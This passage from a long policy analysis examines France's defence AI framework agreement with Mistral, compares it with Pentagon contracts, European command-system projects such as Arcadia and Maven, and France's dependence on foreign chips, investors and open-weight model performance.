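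Constantin also concludes that the American dispute could not take the same form in Europe. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European company that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract. Constantin is probably right about the AI Act, but a ministry could still put pressure on a European company by stopping its orders. A framework agreement without a guaranteed minimum would make that easy.

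Any limits on France's use of Mistral therefore come mainly from rules that bind the state. France has adopted national principles for military AI, and the Paris Declaration, a political statement from an AI summit, calls for human control over weapons that use AI. French governments have said for years that they will not field lethal weapons that act entirely outside human command. That position overlaps with Anthropic's second exclusion but allows a great deal of autonomy under a commander's orders. The Ministère des Armées' *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA* lists AI embedded in weapon systems among the ministry's uses. Surveillance inside France falls under a separate intelligence law.

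Such rules apply to whichever model the forces use, which is an advantage over limits in a single supplier's contract, but a government can change them more easily. Trump's memorandum revoked safeguards from the Biden administration, and Crowell & Moring expected the Pentagon to update its main policy on autonomous weapons soon afterwards.

### The terms side by side

Trending Topics and Constantin compare France and the United States on limits on use. The table adds the other main terms, based on what the governments and companies have published. The last row also draws on general French procurement law, which lets a public buyer end a contract in the public interest, usually with compensation.

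| Term | French agreement with Mistral | Pentagon agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | One; the ministry can buy elsewhere | Four in July 2025; eight for classified networks in May 2026, without Anthropic. Later additions unknown |
| Form and length | Framework agreement, three years | July 2025: development awards, two years. May 2026: agreements of unknown length |
| Ceiling | Unknown | July 2025: $200 million per company. May 2026: unknown |
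| Where the model runs | "France's own infrastructure"; exact systems unknown | Classified and unclassified military networks; ownership of the computers unknown |
| Who may adapt it | Mistral, on defence data; the ministry's own rights unknown | Suppliers; the Pentagon's own rights unknown |
| Excluded uses | Unknown; Mensch's remarks suggest none | Anthropic: two exclusions, which the Pentagon rejected. May 2026: "lawful operational use"; any further limits unknown |
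| Who can end the service | The ministry can end the contract. Mistral cannot switch off a disconnected copy, but its right to end the licence is unknown | The government can end a contract. Since June 2026 suppliers need approval to disable a model in military use |

The phrase "lawful operational use" comes from the Pentagon's May announcement. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumes that the other seven companies accepted the same terms as OpenAI. That would be consistent with the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, but the contracts could differ in detail.

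The United States has published more than France about money and suppliers. Neither has said much about how its forces use the models, and Warren's office criticised the Pentagon in its letter for telling Congress and the public so little. Much of what outsiders know about the American terms became public only because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Similar problems in a French contract could go unnoticed as long as both parties were satisfied with it.

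### What a buyer should settle in the contract

A February 2026 study from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, helps in judging both cases. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* that purchasing is one of the main ways a state can carry out its legal duties and political promises on military AI. They drew on public documents, interviews and closed workshops with officials and other experts. The Canadian and Dutch defence ministries paid for the project.

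A buyer should decide what it needs before inviting bids, and write requirements that it can check and put into a contract. The contract should specify what the supplier must deliver and prove, who is responsible for particular risks and failures, and what each side must do. Goussac and Boulanin also want governments to publish their expectations, including acceptable error rates, the documents suppliers must provide, and testing methods. The buyer needs enough expertise of its own to test a supplier's claims.

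The study covers AI for planning, preparing and conducting operations, and excludes support work such as logistics. It would cover planning a naval mission, the robotic unit Pendragon and much of what the Pentagon does with Maven, but not a tool that summarises maintenance reports. A French framework that covers all these uses under one set of general terms would need stricter conditions in its orders for operational work.

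Both governments could start by defining the uses more precisely. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would have to specify whether a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator has two seconds to stop an attack that the software has chosen. A ban on mass surveillance would have to specify how many people's records an analyst may combine, and for what purpose. The term "any lawful use" leaves these questions to government lawyers. Anthropic's exclusions left more for the two sides to argue about later, and a supplier and a commander might interpret them differently.

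Error rates are easier to put into a contract, though checking them takes a lot of testing. Suppose the French navy requires a model to misread a depth or a restricted area in fewer than 1 of every 100 mission plans. A model with a true error rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of making no errors in 300 independent test plans. That result would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the model met the requirement, provided the test plans resembled real ones. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the navy would need about 3,000 plans without an error.

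These tests cover only the version the navy tried. Goussac and Boulanin point out that traditional purchasing assumes a finished product that changes little, while suppliers increasingly sell AI as a service that they continually update. An update could fix one mistake and introduce another, so the navy would have to run its 300 plans again. A contract should require the supplier to announce changes in advance and let the buyer keep the old version until the new one passes the tests.

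The June memorandum gives the Pentagon part of this protection by requiring approval for changes. But slow approval could leave a known security flaw in place, so agencies need a fast procedure for urgent repairs. France can get similar protection by holding a copy of the weights, if its licence lets the ministry decide when to update. That protection would be much weaker if Mistral managed the servers.

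Responsibility for failures is the hardest term to judge from outside, and neither the French nor the American government has published the terms that would show who pays. If a naval plan sends a ship into danger, the cause might be Mistral's original model, later fine-tuning, bad data from the ministry or an officer who did not check the result. The contract could require each side to keep records of its part so that investigators can find the cause. France has an advantage here because AMIAD's engineers could examine the model.

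Both contracts should also include terms for ending the relationship. The Pentagon needed more than six months to move most of its classified work away from a supplier that had offered to help. A three-year French contract should therefore let the ministry keep using the existing weights for more than six months after it expires, and require the ministry to test a replacement on the same tasks before the end date. The ministry should also own any versions fine-tuned on its data, since a new supplier could not easily recreate them without access to the original secret records.

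## Responses from European governments, the EU and NATO

Most of France's partners have not copied its agreement with Mistral. Luxembourg had a military contract with the company before France did, Germany is building its own software, and Britain works with the American company Palantir. France has also been trying to interest its allies in a larger project, a command and control system called Arcadia, which Mistral is helping to develop.

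### Luxembourg's earlier contract

The Luxembourg government signed a partnership with Mistral on 17 June 2025, six months before France notified the company of its framework agreement. The defence minister, one of the ministers representing the government, also signed a separate contract for Mistral to work with the Luxembourg Armed Forces and bring AI tools into their activities, according to the Government of Luxembourg's *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership* (2025). The French ministry had only its research memorandum with Mistral at the time, so Luxembourg cannot have been following the framework agreement.

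Luxembourg's partnership with Mistral is mostly civilian. The government wanted tools for its public administration, as well as research on AI that can explain its results, and Mistral agreed to open offices in the country. The government did not disclose the price or say what its soldiers would use Mistral's tools for.

Luxembourg said that all the products would run on site and that sensitive data would stay under the state's "exclusive control". It called this "data sovereignty". That is narrower than sovereign AI in the strict sense, because Luxembourg still needs a French company for new versions of the model. A country of about 700,000 people could hardly train a competitive model itself, so it had to choose between foreign suppliers. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that by choosing Mistral, Luxembourg was affirming its commitment to "European strategic autonomy". German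 officials have been less willing to regard relying on a French supplier as independence.

### What Germany and Britain buy

The debate in Germany and Britain is more about software that combines military data than about language models. Palantir is the best-known supplier of such software. The German armed forces have excluded Palantir from their purchase of a defence cloud, according to *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*, an article on the technology news site TNW. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, compared the German debate to "conversations about witchcraft" and argued that the software had proved itself in war.

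Thomas Daum, the head of Germany's cyber defence, gave a practical reason. Rommen (2026) reported in *NATO drills*, for the broadcaster Euronews, that Daum was interested in what the software could do but found it "simply inconceivable" at the moment to let a company's staff into the national database. That objection would apply equally to French engineers. Rommen also writes that Germany will not contract any American companies. This presumably refers only to this kind of data system, since Germany has ordered American F-35 fighters.

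The Bundeswehr is developing its own data-integration platform, but almost nothing about it is public, including who will supply it. One German company with a suitable product is Helsing, Mistral's partner. On 11 November 2026 it presented Clarity, which compares drone and satellite data to identify military sites and equipment, suggests responses, and requires a person to approve any attack, Kim Dong-won reported in ZDNet Korea. In 2023 Germany chose Helsing to help supply AI for an electronic warfare version of its Eurofighter jet, but there is no report that it has bought Clarity.

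Germany buys some sensitive software from France. Its domestic intelligence service, the BfV, chose the French company ChapsVision for work that the American company Palantir had hoped to do. In June 2026 the BfV's French equivalent, the DGSI, announced that it was replacing Palantir with ChapsVision, six months after renewing Palantir's contract.

Britain has stayed closer to Palantir. Its Ministry of Defence announced a strategic partnership with the company in September 2025, after using its software for several years. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of staff of the French army, said Britain was also working on a command system similar to Arcadia and discussing how to connect it to Maven, the Palantir system that NATO uses. Frédéric Vola, a French colonel, said the British concept was well established but some of the technology was still missing. Both officers were promoting a French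 alternative, which may have influenced their account of British progress.

Some smaller countries are looking for alternatives to their existing contracts with Palantir. The Dutch state secretary for defence, Derk Boswijk, told parliament in June that a "fully fledged alternative" to Palantir must be available within two years. Denmark is reportedly looking for local replacements for its seven-year agreement with the company. Both countries could buy Arcadia, but neither has said it will.

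### What Arcadia does

Armies now collect more information than a commander's staff can read. Arcadia combines battlefield data into a single picture. The French army, the general staff and the ministry's digital commission have been working on it with Mistral, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus. It builds on Artemis, a ministry project for processing large amounts of defence data.

When a drone films six vehicles near a bridge, a radar detects movement on the same road, and a patrol reports hearing engines, software of this kind has to work out whether the three reports concern the same vehicles. If they do, it has to show the vehicles once on the map, with the time and source of each report. A mistake could show the commander 18 vehicles instead of six, and a language model could not correct it later without going back to the original reports.

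The army has a language model called Berthier, named after Napoleon's chief of staff, to help officers use this information. Justel said in a briefing that it summarises reports, finds operational data and helps to draft possible courses of action (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*, Defense News). In the example, the options might be to hold the bridge, destroy it or withdraw, and the commander decides which to take.

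That leaves a person responsible, but the software can still influence the choice. A commander with ten minutes to choose between three drafts is unlikely to think of a fourth, and may not notice that all three depend on the same mistaken report. People therefore keep more control when staff have time to check the sources and write their own options.

Ruitenberg writes that the army developed Berthier itself, but does not say whether it trained the model from scratch or fine-tuned an existing one. Fine-tuning is more likely because AMIAD has limited computing power. Mistral's exact share of Arcadia is also unknown.

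Arcadia's most distinctive feature is that it keeps data on servers in the field, to which command posts will connect. The servers form a mesh network, so each can exchange data with several others instead of relying on one distant centre. A brigade that loses its link to headquarters can go on working with the data on its own server. Justel gave this as the main advantage and said the arrangement was also easier to put in place. In April C4ISRNET (2026) quoted another French commander, General Desmeulles, as saying the forces were on track to develop "a true distributed working capability".

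The design also has drawbacks. Two brigades that lose contact will soon have different pictures of the same battle, and the system must reconcile them when the link returns. Servers near the front are easier to destroy or capture than a data centre, and they have less room for processors, so a large language model may not fit on them.

### Comparison with Maven

NATO personnel began training in August 2025 on the alliance's version of the Maven Smart System, which comes from the Pentagon's Project Maven. According to Defence Matters, the system analyses drone footage, satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports to find patterns and identify possible targets so that commanders can act faster. Questions about AI-assisted targeting in Iran have made Maven controversial, especially over its speed, harm to civilians and who is accountable for mistakes.

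Arcadia and Maven do broadly the same job. French officials emphasise Arcadia's drafting of courses of action, while accounts of Maven focus more on finding targets, but NATO also uses Maven for planning. The systems differ mainly in ownership, design and progress.

| | Arcadia | NATO's version of Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | French forces with Mistral, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus | Palantir |
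| Where the data is | Linked servers at command posts | More centralised, according to French officials |
| Stage reached | Tests; in service at the end of 2027 at the earliest | In use since 2025 |
| Connections with NATO | Tested at a NATO exercise in June 2026 | Integrated with more than ten NATO systems by June 2026 |
| NATO's networking standards | Designed to comply | Palantir says it follows the principles; certification not complete in June 2026 |

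Lausson (2026) gives the date for Arcadia's entry into service in *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »*, a report on the system's presentation to the press on 29 September. By the time Arcadia enters service, NATO will have had more than two years' experience with Maven.

The last row of the table covers Federated Mission Networking, a set of standards that lets allied forces connect their networks for an operation. Justel said Maven had not integrated the standards' requirements. Palantir replied that Maven was "compliant with the principles" and that it was working with NATO towards certification. A NATO spokesman, Martin O'Donnell, said Maven was compatible with other systems and that members were free to choose their own. A system can exchange data with others before it has passed every formal test, so these statements conflict less than they seem to.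 Arcadia is designed to comply with the standards, but that does not mean it is certified.

Justel also wanted to avoid the old arrangement in which the army gives one manufacturer a system "and then everything goes via them". Arcadia has an open architecture, so any company can connect its product and none exclusively owns the data. Kim Pil-su of Naver Cloud proposed something similar for South Korea. Both approaches carry the risk that the forces will come to depend on whoever maintains the central parts.

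A country could use both Arcadia and Maven. Ruitenberg reports that Palantir would welcome integration with Arcadia. France could command its own troops with Arcadia and exchange data with a NATO headquarters that uses Maven.

### The June exercise and its coverage

France planned to deploy Arcadia at NATO's Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise in Poland from 8 to 26 June 2026. At this annual exercise, technicians connect their countries' systems and check whether data arrives correctly. The Middle East Observer's *Europe Tests AI Alternative to Palantir's Battlefield System* (2026) reported that the deployment had begun by mid-June and misleadingly described it as a move to "battlefield testing". A good result would show that a position sent from Arcadia appears in the right place on an ally's map, but not that Arcadia helps commanders make better decisions.

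Neither France nor NATO appears to have published results from the exercise. France showed Arcadia to the press three months later and continued to offer it to allies. This suggests that the exercise did not go disastrously, but France had invested in the system and might have done the same after a mediocre test.

The foreign coverage drew on Ruitenberg, much as many outlets had drawn on one Reuters report in January. Rommen called Arcadia a "European alternative", although she described all the developers she named as French firms. She added useful context on the Netherlands, Germany and Denmark. Her English headline described an "alternative to US system", while Euronews' Arabic edition made a much bigger claim about the same exercise, that France was challenging American dominance in AI.

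In Taiwan, the *Liberty Times* article *AI當參謀？* (2026) also presented Arcadia as a challenge to an American platform and explained the French concern with digital sovereignty. It cited Vola as saying that Berthier can combine information from drones, radar and electronic warfare and automatically produce plans of action, though people make the final decision. Justel had said only that the model would help staff draft such plans.

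The newspaper was also more sceptical than Euronews. It doubted whether Arcadia would spread widely in NATO, because Maven was already connected to so many of the alliance's systems and France still had to prove the technology and make it work with other countries' systems. Taiwan depends heavily on American weapons, but the article did not argue that it should follow France, whereas South Korean writers had drawn that kind of lesson from the Mistral agreement.

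### The EU funding decision

The European Commission refused to recognise Arcadia as a "European Defence Project of Common Interest". La Lettre, a French political news site, reported on 14 October that the project had failed to win European funding, but Politico had already described the decision on 3 September, citing internal German government notes. TNW's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports* (2026) summarises Politico's report.

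The Commission initially set aside €3.3 million in grants for Arcadia, and France tried unsuccessfully to keep the money. The only reason given in the notes is that the project did not meet the criteria. La Lettre's *IA militaire* (2026) gives the better-known explanation, that Arcadia was "trop franco-français" (too purely French) for the time being. The successful projects brought together about ten manufacturers from several countries. France may apply again when Arcadia is more mature.

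The €3.3 million would matter little to a programme whose cost La Lettre's *Thales* (2026) puts in the billions of euros. It would be less than 0.2% of even €2 billion. European status would have mattered more to France as evidence that Arcadia was a shared project, which would have made it easier to sell to neighbours.

Calling Arcadia entirely French is a slight overstatement. German officials counted Airbus among the French companies, but it is a European group in which the French and German states hold similar stakes, and its defence division is headquartered near Munich. Thales is also competing with ChapsVision and Systematic, a Danish company, for Arcadia contracts, because the French forces want to open the programme to more suppliers. France would have a better case in Brussels if Systematic won a substantial part of the work, but one foreign subcontractor would still not give another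 government any say in how the system develops.

### National and European sovereignty

In July 2026 President Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, signed a declaration on defence cooperation. They agreed to examine a "European sovereign digital backbone" that would combine satellite, drone, radar and signals intelligence. The declaration named Arcadia "as well as comparable German solutions", leaving open whose software the backbone would use. The two leaders did not commit to building it, although TNW's headline called the agreement a pledge to build a rival to Palantir.

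The German notes show that officials feared adopting Arcadia would replace dependence on an American company with dependence on a French one. They wrote that working with Arcadia "must not undermine national efforts" to build Germany's own platform. They also accepted that Germany would have to share information with the French system, so any platform it builds must be able to connect to Arcadia.

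Both governments call these projects "sovereign", but a system can be sovereign for France without being sovereign for Germany. For Arcadia to be sovereign for Germany in the strict sense, Germany would need to be able to run, change and maintain it without France's permission. That would be possible if France handed over the source code and weights and allowed German engineers to modify them. France would then lose some control over a system that its own forces rely on, and French companies would lose income from maintaining it. If France kept those rights, Germany would be a customer even if the system were labelled European.

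German suspicion is about industrial competition as well as security. Each country has companies that want the work, and the joint fighter project between France, Germany and Spain collapsed in 2026 after years of disputes between Dassault and Airbus. Germany chose ChapsVision for its intelligence service, which suggests that it does not object to all French software. A command system may be more sensitive because it affects how a whole army fights and would be very hard to replace in a war.

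Separate systems that follow common standards would avoid the argument over ownership. They would cost more, since France and Germany would each pay to develop similar functions, and any update to one system could break its connection to the other. A jointly owned system would in theory cost less to develop, but the partners would have to agree on who decides what it does, which has proved difficult in the fighter project. National systems with a tested connection are therefore the most likely outcome for now. Smaller countries would then have to choose between a French, a German and an American supplier.

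Luxembourg has no large defence software industry to protect, so it loses little by accepting a French model. Germany would gain less from such an offer because it could plausibly build the software itself.

### The planned centre in Rennes

France has also made a proposal that requires less of its allies, the International Center for Artificial Intelligence in Defence (ICAID). The Ministère des Armées announced the centre on 12 November 2026 and plans to open it in Rennes in summer 2027. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l’IA de défense* (2026), it will bring together experts from several countries to share experience and work out common methods for evaluating and deploying military AI, but will not develop AI for the forces. AMIAD will continue to build tools for the French forces.

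Common tests would be useful whichever system a country buys. If France and Germany used the same test to measure how often their software misidentifies a vehicle, a commander could judge how far to trust an ally's report, and neither country would have to give up its own platform. In a first example of the approach, eight teams, three of them foreign, spent three days in Rennes that month trying to make better use of staff maps for military logistics.

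Euronews' *France to spearhead new AI defence resilience centre with partner nations* (2026) reported that France wants NATO to recognise the centre. France had originally planned a NATO centre of excellence, which member states run and pay for and the alliance accredits. In October, La Lettre's *Paris wins London and Berlin's backing for NATO AI centre in Brittany* (2026) described support from Britain, Germany and Italy despite early American resistance, and gave Christmas as the target for NATO's approval. But NATO had paused creating new centres while it reviewed its policy, and was closing an existing one in Utrecht. By the time of the announcement, France had decided to go ahead without waiting for NATO's approval. Recognition could still be difficult later because NATO makes such decisions by consensus, so the United States could block it.

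The membership is not final. On 13 November Le Monde Informatique reported that six allies were interested but none had officially committed. At a conference on 19 and 20 November, representatives of 22 countries were due to discuss how the centre would work, and *La France lance un centre international de l’IA de défense à Rennes* (Boero, 2026) gave the date of its official launch as 20 November. That evening *Fünf EU-Länder planen Zentrum für KI in der Verteidigung* (Frank, 2026) reported that Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Sweden wanted to found an international centre for defence AI, almost certainly this one. Britain, which had backed the plan in October, is not on that list. It may still join, as the report was about EU countries and the partners do not plan to formalise their commitments until March 2027.

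Funding was also undecided in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *France Seeks NATO Recognition for Planned Rennes Defense AI Center* (2026), which cites Reuters. The centre should have at least 34 civilian and military staff, 17 of them French. If the four other countries in Frank's report split the remaining posts equally, each would send about four people. With half the staff, France could easily dominate the work, and allies that found Arcadia too French might object to the centre's test methods for the same reason. The partners could reduce that risk by sharing the senior posts and publishing the methods, but they have not yet announced how they will govern the centre.

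## How much foreign dependence the French arrangement leaves

Foreign writers who treated France as an example of independence mostly had Mistral's language models in mind. But an officer who wants a summary of a maintenance report needs more than a language model. The model runs on chips, was trained on data, and reaches the officer's screen through an application, and investors pay for the next version. Many of the companies involved are foreign, and France would feel the loss of some much sooner than others.

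The table assumes that the ministry runs Mistral's models on its own servers. The timings are estimates.

| Layer | Main suppliers | If they stopped supplying | When the French forces would feel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia (United States), using factories in Taiwan | Installed chips keep working, with no additions or replacements | At the next expansion; after some years on existing machines |
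| Computers | Hewlett Packard Enterprise (United States) and Orange (France), for Asgard | The machine keeps working until parts fail | Months to years |
| Cloud capacity | Mistral and other providers | Work on rented computers stops | At once, but only for work outside the ministry's servers |
| Model weights | Mistral | Installed copies keep working, with no new versions | Within months for hard tasks, perhaps never for easy ones |
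| Training data | Sources in many countries; the ministry for military data | Finished models are unaffected | When Mistral trains its next model |
| Applications | The ministry, Mistral and French manufacturers | Software keeps working, with no repairs or changes | Weeks to months |
| Capital | American, Dutch, South Korean and European investors | Mistral has to spend less | A year or more |

### Chips and computers

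Hardware is the most foreign part of the arrangement. In October 2024 the ministry awarded the contract for Asgard, its classified AI supercomputer, to the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Orange. It chose Mont-Valérien, a fort just west of Paris, as the site (Ministère des Armées, 2024). According to RSIS, HPE designed the machine, Nvidia supplied the processors, and Orange manages the software.

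If the US government banned both American companies from dealing with the French forces, Asgard would keep working at first, because French citizens maintain it and it has no internet connection through which a supplier could switch it off. It would lose capacity slowly as parts broke. If 5% of the processors failed each year and the ministry could not replace them, 77% would still work after five years (0.95^5). Technicians could move a model from a broken server to a working one.

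A ban would affect the ministry sooner if it needed more computing power. Asgard began operating about eleven months after the contract award, so a new machine takes about a year even when chips are available. AMIAD wants to train models as well as run them, and its computing power was already tight in early 2025, so it would notice a shortage of processors long before the old ones wore out.

France could replace Hewlett Packard Enterprise more easily than Nvidia. The French government has renationalised the supercomputer maker Bull, which leads a €387 million contract for the European machine Lumi-AI, as Kelly (2026) reports in *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*. Bull is also spending €80 million to modernise its factory in Angers. But the AI servers it builds there contain Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Leroy (2026) in *Bull fabrique les supercalculateurs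 qui feront tourner l'IA de demain*.

The French nuclear weapons programme has the same dependence. The military division of the atomic energy commission (CEA) uses the EXA1-HE supercomputer for the simulations that replace nuclear tests. Eviden, the French group that then included Bull's supercomputer business, built it with 477 computing nodes based on Nvidia chips, insideHPC (2024) reported. The programme also depended on American technology in the 1960s, when the US government refused to license the sale of large computers to it.

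Switching from Nvidia to its main competitor, AMD, would not reduce the dependence much, because AMD is American too. For Alice Recoque, a European supercomputer near Paris, the buyers chose Eviden, AMD and SiPearl, a European company that designs central processors, according to CEA's *News 2025* (2025). Central processors direct a computer's work, but accelerators do most of the arithmetic for a large AI model, and SiPearl offers no substitute for them. In 2024 the ministry promised an industrial plan for defence supercomputers, with research on new designs and support for innovation. Those are early steps, and a competitive European accelerator is probably many years away.

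### Mistral's deal with Microsoft

In July 2026 Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe. In their joint press release, Microsoft and Mistral (2026) describe Microsoft as a customer. Mistral will install thousands of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, and Microsoft will use part of that capacity for its own cloud and AI services. Microsoft did not buy a new stake in Mistral, although the headline of the Reuters report, Dastin's *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, makes the deal sound like an investment.

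Mistral is renting computers to Microsoft, so Microsoft could not shut down the French ministry's models by leaving. If it left, Mistral would lose a very large customer and might have to delay its data centres, which would probably affect its models a year or two later. If Microsoft stays and processors run short, its contract might give it first claim on machines that Mistral needs for training. Outsiders cannot judge how likely that is, because Mensch declined to give Reuters the details.

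The deal also puts Mistral's models on Microsoft's software. One version, Azure Local, runs in the customer's own data centre and can work with no outside connection. A ministry that chose it would run a French model on an American platform. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters that the combination would give customers "continuous and assured access". Microsoft can promise not to cut off access itself, but it could not refuse an order from Washington like the one Anthropic received in June. A disconnected installation would keep working for a time after such an order, but without updates.

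French forces can avoid this layer by installing Mistral's models directly. Most of its customers already run them in their own data centres and cloud environments, according to Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). Mistral wants to build up to one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030 and is asking European companies for multi-year commitments to help pay for it. It also now offers GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its platform. Its idea of sovereignty therefore depends more on who controls the computers and the weights than on who trained the model.

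South Korean readers could read about the Microsoft deal in ZDNet Korea two days after the announcement. Lee Na-yeon's *미스트랄, MS 손잡고 유럽 AI 판 키운다* (이나연, 2026) presented the deal as a way to serve European demand for data sovereignty and quoted Mensch as saying that it would close a small gap in Europe's computing capacity.

### Weights and training data

Mistral's most capable model is Mistral Large 4, which it nicknamed "le Chonk". Mistral says it trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres. It released a preview on 6 October 2026 and the weights on 29 October. Maier (2026) explains in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that anyone may download, change and use the weights, but a company that offers the model as a service needs a separate licence.

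The ministry could therefore obtain this model without the framework agreement, and Mistral could not take the files back. Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion weights, which take up about 1.05 terabytes at one byte each. A server with eight Nvidia B200 processors has about 1.4 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the model with some room for the text it is processing. Running the model is expensive, though, and LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) describes that cost as the model's biggest weakness.

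If Mistral closed, or a foreign company bought it and stopped serving the French forces, an installed model would still summarise maintenance reports as well as it does today. AMIAD's engineers could fine-tune it for new vehicles and abbreviations. They would find it much harder to train a successor, which needs thousands of processors and staff who know how to use them.

Training data is a less immediate concern because nobody can withdraw it from a finished model. Large 4 was trained on text in more than 160 languages, so much of its data must have come from outside France. Publishers and websites could refuse to supply data for the next model. Mistral also used annotators from Surge AI, an American company, to compare Large 4's code with that of four other models, but another company could do that job. The ministry already owns the data that matters most for military fine-tuning.

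### Mistral's investors

Mistral is a French company with many foreign owners. ASML became its largest shareholder in a funding round in September 2025. Nvidia, which had invested earlier, also took part in that round, according to École polytechnique (2025). Nvidia is both a part-owner of Mistral and its most important supplier, which gives it a commercial reason to keep selling to Mistral, but the American government decides what it may export.

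A year later Samsung helped lead the €3 billion round. Landauro and Howcroft, in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*, name Samsung Electronics, the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund and the American firm PSG Equity as joint leaders. Jang Yu-mi (장유미, 2026), in *ASML 이어 삼성도 베팅*, says Samsung's chip division led the round and calls the other two co-leaders. The new investors include the American asset manager BlackRock and Luxembourg, whose armed forces are also a Mistral customer, according to Jin Kwang-sung (진광성, 2026), in *삼성전자가 주도한 30억 유로 투자*.

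None of these new shareholders is likely to control the company. If the €21 billion valuation includes the new money, the round's investors together bought about 14% of Mistral (€3 billion ÷ €21 billion). Reports in July said Samsung might invest up to €1 billion, which would buy less than 5%. Investors may have negotiated rights beyond their votes, and they can sell their shares or refuse to fund the next round, but they cannot switch off a model in a French military data centre or demand their money back.

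A refusal would matter because Mistral needs a lot of capital. Techzine reported that the company expected annual recurring revenue to reach $1 billion by the end of 2026 and had borrowed €723 million from seven banks for infrastructure. Without new investors, Mistral could probably serve existing customers for some time, but it would have to build fewer data centres and train smaller models. The French state could invest more itself, and French law lets it block a foreign takeover of a company in defence or critical technology.

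Samsung's investment also complicates the South Korean case for domestic models. Its chip division plans to build an AI system on Mistral's technology and run it only on Samsung's own computers, so that designs and manufacturing data stay within the company. Jang reports that Samsung preferred Mistral to a South Korean AI company partly because Mistral competes less directly with Samsung. If a French model run on Samsung's own computers is safe enough for some of South Korea's most valuable industrial secrets, data protection alone is a weak reason for the army to insist on a domestic one.

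AI processors need large amounts of fast memory, and South Korean companies make much of it, so France's supposedly independent AI relies on South Korean industry as well as American. Jang describes Mistral as a possible buyer of Samsung's memory chips, though nobody has confirmed a supply contract.

### RSIS on the limits of French sovereignty

In April 2026, RSIS published one of the few foreign analyses of France's claim to independence. Marine Ourahli and Maÿlis Mennesson found the country strong in the upper layers of AI technology. Safran had bought the image analysis company Preligens in 2024, and Thales was working with the shipbuilder Naval Group to put AI into naval combat systems. They found France weak in capital markets, advanced chip production and computing infrastructure. They concluded that it could achieve "operational autonomy" for its forces but was unlikely to become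 technologically independent, which they called "bounded sovereignty".

The French ministry does not dispute the weakness in hardware. According to RSIS, the ministry for now wants strict data security when it deals with foreign companies, and in the long run it wants European hardware.

Ourahli and Mennesson define sovereignty as the ability to manage dependence on others. This definition is too broad, because almost any customer with a careful contract could then call itself sovereign. Their distinction between operating a system and being independent is more useful. France can operate a model on its own servers for as long as they last, but it cannot replace them without American consent.

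Events in the following months mostly support the RSIS analysis. The June order against Anthropic showed how quickly Washington could cut off foreigners. Mistral then raised more capital than RSIS might have expected, but much of it came from abroad.

The budget figures in the RSIS commentary are wrong as printed. RSIS writes that France's military programming law gives the armed forces about $480 billion, including $150 million for AI. It also writes that the government will double the AI budget to $2.3 billion, but doubling $150 million gives $300 million.

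The figures are consistent if they cover different periods. The law provides about €413 billion for 2024 to 2030, or $480 billion at $1.16 to the euro. The $150 million matches the €130 million that the ministry's AI strategy received in 2024 alone, which is the annual sum due to double. The $2.3 billion matches the €2 billion that the government planned to move to AI from the whole seven-year budget, according to *France preps Europe's fastest classified supercomputer for defense AI* (Ruitenberg, 2024).

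Even with the corrected figures, if annual AI spending rose steadily from €130 million to €260 million, the seven-year total would be about €1.4 billion, short of the €2 billion figure. The rest may be for AI inside weapons programmes, which Rondepierre said kept a large part of the money. The full €2 billion would be about 0.5% of the seven-year budget.

### How far the models trail

France gives up the best performance by keeping the model on its own servers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the proprietary leaders, and Amazon's Ergo, an American model, was 177 days behind.

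There is no equivalent figure for Mistral, but its position in the rankings gives a rough idea. The preview of Large 4 scored 38 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind models from four Chinese companies (Downing, 2026, *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). Two weeks later, Kimi scored 55 and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Maier gives the finished Large 4 a score of 26, tenth among 23 models. Mistral had improved the model in the meantime, so the lower score almost certainly comes from a harder version of the index, and scores from different versions cannot be compared.

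Wider studies of open-weight models put the gap at several months. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months on its general index since January 2026. Its research collection, *Open-weight models*, puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for the public ones. Several open-weight models are better than Large 4, so a lag of six to twelve months is a reasonable guess for Mistral.

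South Korea's best models probably trail the leading ones by at least as much as Mistral's do. According to Downing, independent tests in October ranked Mistral's Large 4 as the best model from outside the United States and China, and so ahead of every South Korean model. Kim Sunghoon may still have been right when he said in July that Upstage was overtaking Mistral, because Large 4 did not exist yet.

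A lag in months can be converted into a difference in the length of task a model can complete. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that leading models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For a rough estimate, suppose this length doubles every 3.6 months and the best model now manages 27 hours.

A model that is *L* months behind can then complete tasks that are shorter by a factor of 2^(*L*/3.6).

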